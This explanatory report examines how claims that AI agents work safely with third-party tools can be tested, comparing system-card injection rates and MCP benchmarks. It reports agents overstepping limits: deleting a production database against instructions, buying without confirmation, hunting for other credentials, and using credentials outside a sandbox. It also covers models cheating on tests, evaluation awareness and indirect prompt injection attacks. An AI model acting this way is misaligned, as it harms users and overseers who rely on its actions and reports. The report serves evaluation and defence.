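# How developers' claims about AI models used with third-party tools can be verified

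## What does a claim that a model is safe or reliable with outside tools mean?

AI developers increasingly sell language models that use other companies' software, for example to read a mailbox, search a customer database or fill in a web form. The developers tell customers that the models do this safely and reliably. Such a claim is harder to check than one about a chatbot's answers, because the developer built only part of the system the customer will run. Another company wrote the mailbox software, and the customer chose which accounts to connect and how much the model may do without asking first.

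An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A third-party tool is software that the model can call but that its developer did not build, such as a plugin, a connector or an outside service. Developers usually present their evidence in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that is usually published at release. Agents that did well in testing have sometimes failed in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that internal assessments had rated as capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

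### One task, step by step

Suppose a shop employee asks an AI assistant to answer a customer's email about a late parcel. The model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. It depends on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. The harness first puts the employee's request, the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools into the model's input. The model then produces a short structured request to open the email with the mail tool. The harness passes this request to the tool and adds the returned email to the model's input. Next, the model requests a search of the customer database for the sender's address, and the harness adds the record to the input in the same way. Finally, the model writes a reply and requests that the mail tool send it.

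Safeguards are filters, monitors and blocking systems around the model. One might scan the email for planted instructions before the model receives it, and another might hold the reply until the employee approves it. If the model leaves another customer's address out of the reply because of its training, that behavior is not a safeguard. The distinction matters because a developer's customer can switch off a filter but not the model's training.

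Many products connect the harness to the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. A program that offers tools in this format is an MCP server. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) standardises the messages between the application and the server. The server lists each tool's name, description and accepted inputs; the application sends a call that names a tool and fills in those inputs; and the server returns a result or an error. The Model Context Protocol specification says that users should consent to tool calls, but that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. A claim that a product "supports MCP" therefore means that it is compatible with the standard, and is not evidence that it is safe.

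Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds the environment as a fourth component alongside the model, harness and tools. The environment is where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. Anthropic counts guardrails as part of the harness, while OpenAI lists safeguards separately. Because usage varies, it is safest to write out the configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, settings, harness, tools, permissions and safeguards under test or in use.

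### Three kinds of failure

The shop's assistant may simply do the task wrongly. It may look up the wrong customer, or promise a delivery date that the record does not support. It may also report sending a reply that was never sent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent that says it has booked a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Such errors also vary from run to run. Researchers at Princeton University report that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes.

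A second kind of failure is an action that nobody authorised, even though the task itself may succeed. For example, the employee asked for a reply, and the assistant also issued a refund. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. In one, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic traces many such cases to overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a report of more serious cases from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. The institute had given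 the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In the third kind, outside content hijacks the agent through indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. The customer's email, for example, might contain text telling the assistant to forward other people's messages to a stranger. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST also distinguishes such attacks from harm caused by an uncompromised model.

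Whether an attack counts as a failure can depend on what the test measures. In August 2026 Willison discussed an attack in which a coding agent ran hostile code from a file it had downloaded, although it never followed an instruction from the attacker. A test that counts compromised machines would record a failure there, but one that counts obeyed instructions would not.

The words "safe" and "reliable" do not correspond neatly to these kinds. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to faults and changed wording, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning only that failures have limited consequences. They exclude deliberate attacks, so the shop would learn nothing about hijacking from a high reliability score of this type.

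### Why a test of the model alone does not settle the matter

The danger a tool poses can depend on which other tools the agent has. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) give the example of a tool that searches emails. They use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the abilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The shop's assistant has all three. If it loses permission to send mail, a malicious email can still spoil the draft but no longer has an obvious way to send out the customer's record. Removing that permission doesn't change the model, so its score on any test of the model alone stays the same.

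The number of possible tool combinations makes this difficult for developers. An application with twenty optional connectors allows 2<sup>20</sup> selections, or more than a million, even before permissions are varied. Tools can also change after a user approves them. According to the NSA, an approved MCP server can often gain new capabilities or data access without a new approval. A server's own description of its tools gives little protection, because the server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out.

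*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by one component in isolation. Testing the model alone is still worthwhile because a weakness in it may well affect many products that use it. Finding no weakness is much weaker evidence that a product is safe or reliable, because the harness, tools and permissions remain untested.

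### The parts of a testable claim

The claim "Works safely with your apps" is too vague to test. Whatever goes wrong, the developer can say it meant other apps, other settings or another kind of harm. A testable claim has to specify several things in advance, including which apps, settings and harms it covers.

The first is the configuration, since a result belongs to the combination that produced it. Then come the tasks: answering routine questions about parcels is a different job from settling disputed refunds. The definition of failure must be specific enough for two people to reach the same verdict on the same run, and it should cover severity as well as frequency. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as

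safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 2 of 100 tasks, once trivially and once as badly as the scale allows, has an average severity of 0.625 and scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.625 = 0.9875. That looks excellent, and one of the hundred customers may have lost everything in the account. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability average for this reason: averages bury rare disasters.

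The failure rate is the share of trials in which the defined failure occurs, and the attack success rate is the failure rate under attack. Testers calculate the attack success rate per scenario (one test situation) or per attempt (one try at a scenario), and they need to state which they used. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and succeeds exactly once in each, the attack success rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per scenario.

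The conditions include the attacker, if there is one. An adaptive attacker, a person or program that changes its attacks in response to the model's behavior, poses a harder challenge than a fixed test set, which uses the same tasks or attacks for every model. Developers should state what the attacker controls, what the attacker can observe and how many attempts are allowed.

Finally, a claim needs a comparison, because without one a reader can hardly tell whether a rate is good or bad. Willison reports an Anthropic study of auto mode, a setting of its agent Claude Code in which an automatic classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions. The classifier would have blocked 89% of a set of clearly dangerous commands. The human testers refused only 13.6%, so the classifier did much better than they did, even though it would have let 11% through.

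With these parts in place, the vague sentence might become the following, with invented figures:

> Assistant version 4.1 runs at its default settings with mail connector A, customer database B and the injection filter on, and it can send replies without approval. In this setup, it discloses one customer's data to another person in fewer than 5 of 1,000 ordinary shop emails. In 100 further scenarios, an attacker writes one incoming email, sees the assistant's response and gets ten attempts. Customer data leaves the shop in at most 3 of these scenarios. Version 4.0 leaked data in 12 of the same scenarios.

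A tester who repeated the second part and found leaks in 20 scenarios would have strong evidence against the claim. The claim doesn't cover wrong delivery dates or unrequested refunds, each of which would need its own definition and rate.

### Which evidence for which claim

Different kinds of claims need different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sorts claims into three groups and recommends a set-up and a list of evidence for each.

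| Claim | Recommended set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can complete tasks of a given type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness and tools; methods for drawing out performance; effort, cost and time; why the set-up is a fair proxy for the claimed capability |
| Safeguard performance: the safeguards withstand a given behaviour or attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary | The behaviour at issue; the exact safeguards; the attack strategy and its harness; the attacker's budget or effort |
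| Comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring and harness; budget and cost; known limitations |

The shop's claim about malicious emails belongs in the second row, and the comparison of versions 4.1 and 4.0 belongs in the third. Everyday reliability fits the table less well, because a capability test aims to measure the best performance a system can credibly produce, while the shop wants to know what happens in ordinary use with the default settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluators, tells testers who measure reliability or typical performance to make sure their results reflect how the model would perform in practice.

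The table has no row for the unrequested refund. The assistant can issue refunds and was not attacked, so the shop needs to know the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to issue one unasked. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should test claims about propensity or misalignment, and adds that a harness built for longer tasks may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour that appear. The government network's guide also leaves propensity tests out of its scope. Such tests are further complicated by evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Its good conduct in the test may then not carry over to real work. Neither document therefore offers an agreed method for testing this kind of failure, which is arguably the hardest of the three for customers to foresee.

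### Checking the number and checking the claim

A tester can confirm a developer's figure and still have no grounds for accepting the claim the developer bases on it. To check the figure, the tester reruns the same configuration on the same tasks, counts failures in the same way and reads the records of the runs. These checks alone can change a result substantially. OpenAI cites a test of its GPT-5.4 by the evaluation organisation METR, which initially estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the test, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

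Checking the broader claim also requires asking whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure and whether its results hold in real conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science discusses the first question as construct validity and the second as external validity. For the shop, the first question is whether a count of data leaks captures what "safe" means in the claim, and the second is whether the test emails resemble the ones customers write.

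The two checks gave very different results for Claude Code's auto mode. In mid-2026 Cat Wu of Anthropic said that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison reports that the supporting figure came from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts across 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Willison doubted that this was enough. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on one of those models, Opus 5, in auto mode, and said it worked 80% of the time. It was the attack described above, in which the agent runs hostile code without obeying any planted instruction.

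Both results can be correct, because Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection and Rehberger's attack was, strictly speaking, a different type of attack. The phrase "every attack" covered both. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings come with explicit assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For the result of zero in 720, the assumptions would include the type of attack and the date, since Trajectory Labs tested the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026.

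## What do developers publish, and can their figures be compared?

Anthropic and OpenAI both report in their system cards, as percentages, how often indirect prompt injection succeeds against their models. Comparing these percentages seldom shows whose model is safer, because the companies count different things, leave different safeguards running and replace their tests every few months.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5

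Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covers injection in three kinds of work: writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web. For coding and computer use, the attacks come from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, with 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, they come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, with ten attempts at each scenario. The figures below are for Opus 5 with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons at length before it acts.

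| Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding and computer-use rows, "safeguards" means probes, which are filters that inspect a tool's output for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser row, it means auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

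Shade's attacks succeeded about equally often per attempt in coding and computer use, but the successes were distributed differently across scenarios. In coding, Shade succeeded at least once in almost a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of its successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came in a single scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. A customer whose work resembles that scenario therefore faces a much higher risk than the computer-use average of 0.54% suggests, and other customers face a lower one.

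The zero in the browser row attracted the most attention. Most of the credit for it belongs to auto mode, although The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credited the model. Attackers breached 81 of the 129 scenarios against the previous model, Opus 4.8, when it ran without safeguards, but only one when it had the same auto mode safeguards as Opus 5. Against Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, these safeguards reduced the count from 71 to zero. Opus 5 is still a clear improvement when it runs without them.

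The two browser columns also give no figure for customers who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, without auto mode. Anthropic ran this test in Cowork, where the probes always run and auto mode is optional. It compared a model without any safeguards, which no Cowork customer has, with a model in auto mode, which only some customers have. Anthropic explains that it wanted to compare the raw model with its safest configuration, which is a sensible comparison for a researcher.

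### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, reports successful defences instead of successful attacks. An automated attacker called GPT-Red plants instructions in outside content, and OpenAI measures how often the model resists them. The rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means failures fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, Astra reached 99.99%.

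These scores are for Astra, not the cheaper models sold under the same generation number. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's later figure for Sol. If OpenAI used the same test, Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra.

OpenAI also has a test called "Chat Plugins", which is narrower than its name suggests and covers only sensitive or unsafe requests. It uses conversations, based on difficult cases from real use, in which the model can act through connected plugins. OpenAI scores the safety of the model's actions as well as its final answer. Astra did better than earlier models at recognizing harmful requests and avoiding harmful actions. A good score suggests that the model will not help a user do damage through a plugin. The shop in the earlier example could not use that score to learn whether a malicious email could hijack its assistant,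 or whether the assistant looks up the right customer.

A third set of tests more closely resembles the shop's unrequested refund. OpenAI placed its models in realistic applications for email, messaging, sales and project management, and gave them ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted unintended outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. Users get this set of instructions by default.

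| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All kinds, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Sol's overall rate is 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. An advertisement could accurately use either ratio. The second is relevant to someone who uses OpenAI's own products, while the first may be closer for a company that builds its own harness and leaves the policy out. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3% of cases without it and 4.5% with it. All of these rates come from tasks that OpenAI deliberately made treacherous, so they are not estimates of the rates in ordinary office work.

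### The model that answers may not be the model named

Claude Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology, and an older model answers those requests instead. Anthropic's next card, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes these fallbacks in its injection tests for the first time, which complicates comparison.

In the coding test without the probes, 9.26% of attack attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 2.68% against Opus 5. However, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% is therefore close to a score for Opus 4.8 and does not show that Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable to attack than Opus 5.

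The figure is correct, since a customer whose requests set off the classifier would get the older model, but it is a poor guide for other customers. Coding tests full of hostile instructions are likely to set off a cybersecurity classifier far more often than a shop's correspondence. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of attempts, but there too it accounted for most of the successful attacks.

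Opus 5's unprotected coding rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, on what Anthropic presents as the same test. The main reason is probably that Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in September in place of Opus 5, since the model on sale had the same name and the test had 40 scenarios both times.

The September card also corrects an error that Gray Swan discovered. Runs labeled "without thinking" for the newest Claude models had used thinking. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's reported rate without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September. Any comparison that used the July figure as a rate without thinking is mislabeled too. The correction and the fallbacks came at the same time, so readers can't tell from the two cards how much of the increase each one caused.

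Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks mean fewer fallbacks, so an injection score could improve between versions even if the model itself were no harder to hijack.

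Help Net Security also reports a test of unauthorized action, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to contain an agent's actions). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Evaluation awareness may account for part of the drop, since the new models' outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model.

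### Figures for other developers' models

At the beginning of 2026, there were few figures to compare. A VentureBeat review of developers' disclosures at the time credited one developer with publishing numerical injection rates. The article cited Anthropic's own finding that persistent attackers got past its defenses more than half the time. Publishing that result made Anthropic look worse than companies that published nothing.

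Attack success rates are now available for many more models, though often from someone other than the developer. Anthropic's July card reports that an attacker has a 16.5% chance of succeeding against Meta's Muse Spark within 15 attempts. Its September card gives 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result there for any model outside Anthropic. Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, chose to publish these figures, but Gray Swan supplied the test.

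Gray Swan now publishes results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's injection results, again within 15 attacks: 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, slightly more for Anthropic's models, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences in settings can't easily explain a gap as wide as 2% to 94%, though the 0.2-point difference between the two Gemini models is negligible.

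A single tester, Gray Swan, evaluates every developer's model in the tracker, which removes several of the problems described above. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also stops outsiders from inspecting them. A high rank in one of its tables does not guarantee a high rank in another. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of cheating, defined as exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, although other models in its family lead on injection.

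Vendors of security products also publish figures, and their superlatives need checking. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The tracker's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model contradicts this, unless PromptArmor wrote its page before the tracker's results came out.

### One model, two figures

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark is the closest thing to a common measure in the system cards. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. The attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. Gray Swan removes duplicates, keeps attacks that worked well across several models, and replays them against new models. An attack succeeds if the agent does serious harm, for example by leaking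 private data or making a payment. The usual headline figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds.

Anthropic's July card puts this chance at 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's own card, published six weeks later, puts it at 27.0%. It is odd for a company to publish a worse figure for its own model than a competitor did, but the descriptions of the two tests partly explain the difference.

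| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Attacks in the set | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Source of the attacks | Competition in the first quarter of 2026 | Competitions in the first quarter and in April 2026 |
| Safeguards around Sol | Whatever the public service included | Not specified for Sol; on for Astra |

The attacks were certainly not the same, because OpenAI's set includes material from a second competition. A larger set is not automatically harder, since the attacker still gets only 15 attempts at each scenario, and it does not necessarily contain more kinds of attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to collect attacks and then retrained a model on each collection. One tool found 7,132 working attacks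 and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, at worst in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think that many of the 7,132 attacks were the same few tricks in new words. Gray Swan does remove duplicates from its benchmark, but readers can still infer little about the set's difficulty from the count of 1,810.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own model. When Anthropic moved to a set of 1,804 attacks in September, Opus 5 went from 2.0% to 4.8%. The larger set had 37 scenarios where the old one had 28. Suppose that each scenario counts equally, that OpenAI's nearly identical set has the same 37, and that Sol still scored 20.0% on the original 28. The nine new scenarios would then need an average *x* such that

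(28 × 20.0% + 9 × *x*) / 37 = 27.0%,

which gives *x* ≈ 49%. For Opus 5 the same sum gives about 14%. Neither value is far-fetched, given that most models from other developers scored between 24% and 53% on the larger set as a whole. The new scenarios could therefore explain the entire difference.

Anthropic changed both the attacks and its safeguards between July and September, so the rise for Opus 5 does not isolate the effect of the new attacks. The fallbacks seem to have mattered little on this benchmark. With Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that the older model answered and 0.07% of the rest. But the runs that trigger a fallback are not a random sample, and these figures are for a different model from Opus 5.

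Several other causes are possible. Anthropic notes that other companies' models ran on those companies' public services, which may have had extra safeguards. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had safeguards enabled but does not say whether Sol did. It also warns that its figures for older models may reflect later versions, so the September version of Sol may differ slightly from the July version. The amount of reasoning may also have differed.

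The selection of attacks could matter too. Models targeted in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable in July, and in September it dropped the models that recent competitions had targeted. If the April competition included a close relative of Sol, some of the new attacks may work unusually well against Sol. Scores also vary slightly by chance from one run to the next. Sol's September score on the original 1,130 attacks alone would settle the matter, but neither company's card gives it.

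The size of Opus 5's lead over Sol and Astra in resisting attacks depends heavily on which card the figures come from. In July, Anthropic wrote that attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. With the September figures, 27.0% for Sol and 4.8% for Opus 5, the ratio is 5.6. Astra's September figure of 8.5% is more than four times Opus 5's July figure but less than twice its September figure. Opus 5 has the lower rate in every comparison, so the order looks fairly solid.

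### Why both companies retired tests

A test stops being useful for comparison when every new model gets nearly full marks, because the remaining differences are mostly noise. Testers call this saturation. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, an earlier Gray Swan test on which Claude models had been at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI gave the same reason for dropping two injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling".

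Retiring the Connectors test is reasonable, since a column of scores near 100% would suggest progress that the test can no longer detect. But readers can't tell from the cards whether Astra handles the old Connectors attacks better or worse than its predecessors did, and a buyer who uses outside tools might well have looked first for a test with that name. Retiring the test also removes a warning if a later model does worse on those attacks.

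A replacement benchmark seldom uses the same scale as the old one. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a 4.8% chance of being hijacked within 100 attempts on the older benchmark. On the IPI benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% within 15 attempts. These figures do not show that the newer model is safer, because the attacks were different and the attacker had far fewer tries against Mythos 5.

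A test can also change while keeping its name. Anthropic's browser test had 148 environments for Mythos Preview, 129 for Opus 5 and 110 for Fable 5.1. For the earlier Opus 4.5, Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment and calculated the rate only over attacks that the model encountered. By July it allowed ten attempts and had selected environments in which the model always encountered the attack. A trend across these results would therefore reflect changes in the test as well as in the models.

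When a test changes, a developer can keep its figures comparable by running the old and new versions side by side for one release. Anthropic did this in September, when Gray Swan had a stronger version of its coding attacker. Both versions attacked the same models in the same 40 scenarios, without the probes.

| Model | Previous attacker, successful attempts | Stronger attacker, successful attempts |
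|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

The overlap between the two tests shows that low rates on the previous one did not mean the problem was nearly solved. Anthropic considers the new test much more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Even so, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 on the previous test and worse on the new one, so there is no simple conversion between the scales. A buyer who chose Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 based on the previous test would have had reason to choose Fable 5.1 based on the new one.

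### Before setting two figures side by side

OpenAI reports a 99.79% success rate for Astra on its internal test, while Anthropic reports a 0.56% failure rate for Opus 5 on its July coding test. A buyer who wants to know which model is safer would first convert Astra's figure to a failure rate, 0.21%, which makes Astra seem safer than Opus 5.

The buyer also needs to know the denominator of each percentage and the number of attempts allowed per scenario. OpenAI averages over queries to the defending model. Anthropic divides successful attempts by all attempts, but its count by scenario for the same run, 13 of 40, gives a very different impression.

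The choice of attacker matters at least as much. OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red and also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist attacks. A model trained this way may resist that attacker better than it resists others. Anthropic's figure comes from an outside company's attacker that had practiced on earlier Claude models. Neither attacker was used against the other company's model in these tests. The tasks also differ, since Anthropic's figure covers only coding.

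Next, the buyer should check the configuration, including the amount of reasoning and whether another model answered some of the requests. The 0.56% is for Opus 5 with thinking and without probes. With probes it is 0.18%, which would put Opus 5 ahead of Astra's 0.21% and reverse the buyer's conclusion. Finally, the buyer should check for a later card or a correction. In this case, Anthropic's September figure for the same test is 2.68%.

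So these two numbers cannot be used to rank the models. Figures from a single table are usually safer to compare, if the developer gave each model the same attacks, attempts and safeguards. The closest match between companies in these cards is the September IPI results, which were 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts. The two sets differed by six attacks. Anthropic had switched off its injection probes for that test, while OpenAI had safeguards on, so the difference in safeguards is unlikely to account for Fable 5.1's lead. However, older models answered 23% of Fable 5.1's runs.

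## How is a good test of a model with third-party tools built?

Every percentage in a system card depends on choices the testers made before they ran the model. To test the shop's email assistant, they would have to decide whose emails to use, whether to connect the real customer database, and whether to grade the assistant's reply or inspect the shop's records afterwards.

Three public benchmarks for agents with MCP servers differ in these choices. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, has 1,000 tasks that run on real servers. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) turns successful runs on live servers into tasks and scores the effects of an agent's tool calls. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated servers on the tester's own machine so that others can repeat the results.

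### Where the tasks come from

The best tasks for testing a claim about ordinary use would be a sample of real user requests. None of the three benchmarks samples the records of a working product, so their scores do not estimate the share of everyday requests that will succeed. For MCPAgentBench, which comes closest, Liu and colleagues collected 841 user queries and task descriptions from public datasets and matched them to tools, which left 178 tasks. They also adjusted tasks and tools by hand until each task had exactly one correct solution, but real requests often don't have just one.

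Experts wrote the MCP-Atlas tasks from scratch, spending an average of 4.6 hours on each. An expert solved each task with the tools provided, and reviewers then checked the answer and looked for hints that gave the solution away. This process is slow, but it shows that each task could be solved when it was written.

DynamicMCPBench builds tasks mostly automatically. A language model proposes goals that suit the available tools, an agent pursues each goal on live servers, and another model turns each successful run into a task. The software discards a task if the original run fails the task's checks, which happens about a quarter of the time. A company can run the same process on its own servers. One drawback is that the benchmark can only include tasks that an agent has already completed.

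### Real, simulated or recorded tools

MCP-Atlas connects the agent to 36 real servers with 220 tools in total, including web search, maps, Slack, Notion, GitHub and financial data. The agent therefore encounters real request limits, real error messages, and results split over several pages. Because these services change, Bandi and colleagues expect a few tasks to become unsolvable or trivially easy over time.

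To measure how fast this happens, Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 recorded runs on 100 live servers. Only 33% of the recorded effects came out the same. Very few tools had broken. Most of the others still worked but returned different data. Developer tools reproduced their earlier results 90% of the time, compared with 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government sources.

For this reason, the DynamicMCPBench harness replays recorded results when ranking models, so every model faces the same conditions, although the tasks themselves come from live servers. But the recording covers only what the original agent did, so a model that finds a valid route the agent never took gets an error message and fails the task.

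MCPAgentBench has 141 simulated servers with one tool each. The tools have real names, descriptions and inputs, but each one runs a short program that a language model wrote and experts corrected. These tools never go offline or change their data, but they may not work as described.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) looked for mismatches between what tools do and how they are described. In AgentDojo, an older safety benchmark, at least 5 of the 25 simulated tools that change something, such as a calendar or a bank account, did not match their descriptions. For example, the tool for cancelling a calendar event is described as removing the event from the calendar, but cancelled events still appear in the listings.

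MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated patient records, has a more serious problem. When an agent tries to change a record, the harness returns a success message without making the change, and the scorer accepts that message as evidence. The benchmark's creators documented this, but the agent isn't told. The success rates for these tasks, which run up to 71.33%, therefore show how often agents sent a correct request, not whether they can tell if a patient's record was really updated.

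### What the agent is told and offered

If a test prompt names the tool to use, the test doesn't measure whether the model can find the right one. In ordinary use, a shop employee might ask where a parcel is without naming the database tool or the fields to fill in. Prompts in MCP-Atlas don't name the server, tool or input either. In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on controls for online advertising, plus the start date and location of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate". The agent has to work out that the campaign data is in Notion.

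That task needs three tools, and the agent also gets nine distractors, which are plausible tools that don't help. Some search Slack, and others open individual Notion pages. On average, an agent in MCP-Atlas sees 15.2 tools per task and needs 4.1 of them. Almost all tasks (98.6%) require tools from at least two servers.

An agent's accuracy depends heavily on the number of distractors, which are tools it is given but doesn't need. In DynamicMCPBench, the agent normally gets the necessary tools plus a fixed set of distractors, half of which share a name with a tool on another server. When Kamiński and colleagues gave the agent all 1,168 tools in their catalog, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points. A customer who connects every available app should therefore expect worse results than those from a test with a short list of tools.

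The effect also depends on how the agent gets the list of tools. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested gateways, which are programs that connect an agent to many MCP servers at once, by adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Task success fell slightly when the gateway showed the agent the whole list, and hardly changed when the agent could search for tools as it needed them.

### Deliberate faults

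Outside services time out, reject logins and change their input formats. A test on live servers will include some of these faults by chance, so one model may face fewer or milder faults than another. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) avoids this by giving each task a fixed plan of faults, which the harness repeats for every model. The plan can include timeouts, request limits, changed formats and misleading error messages. Each task also limits steps, calls and retries, so an agent can't succeed by retrying indefinitely.

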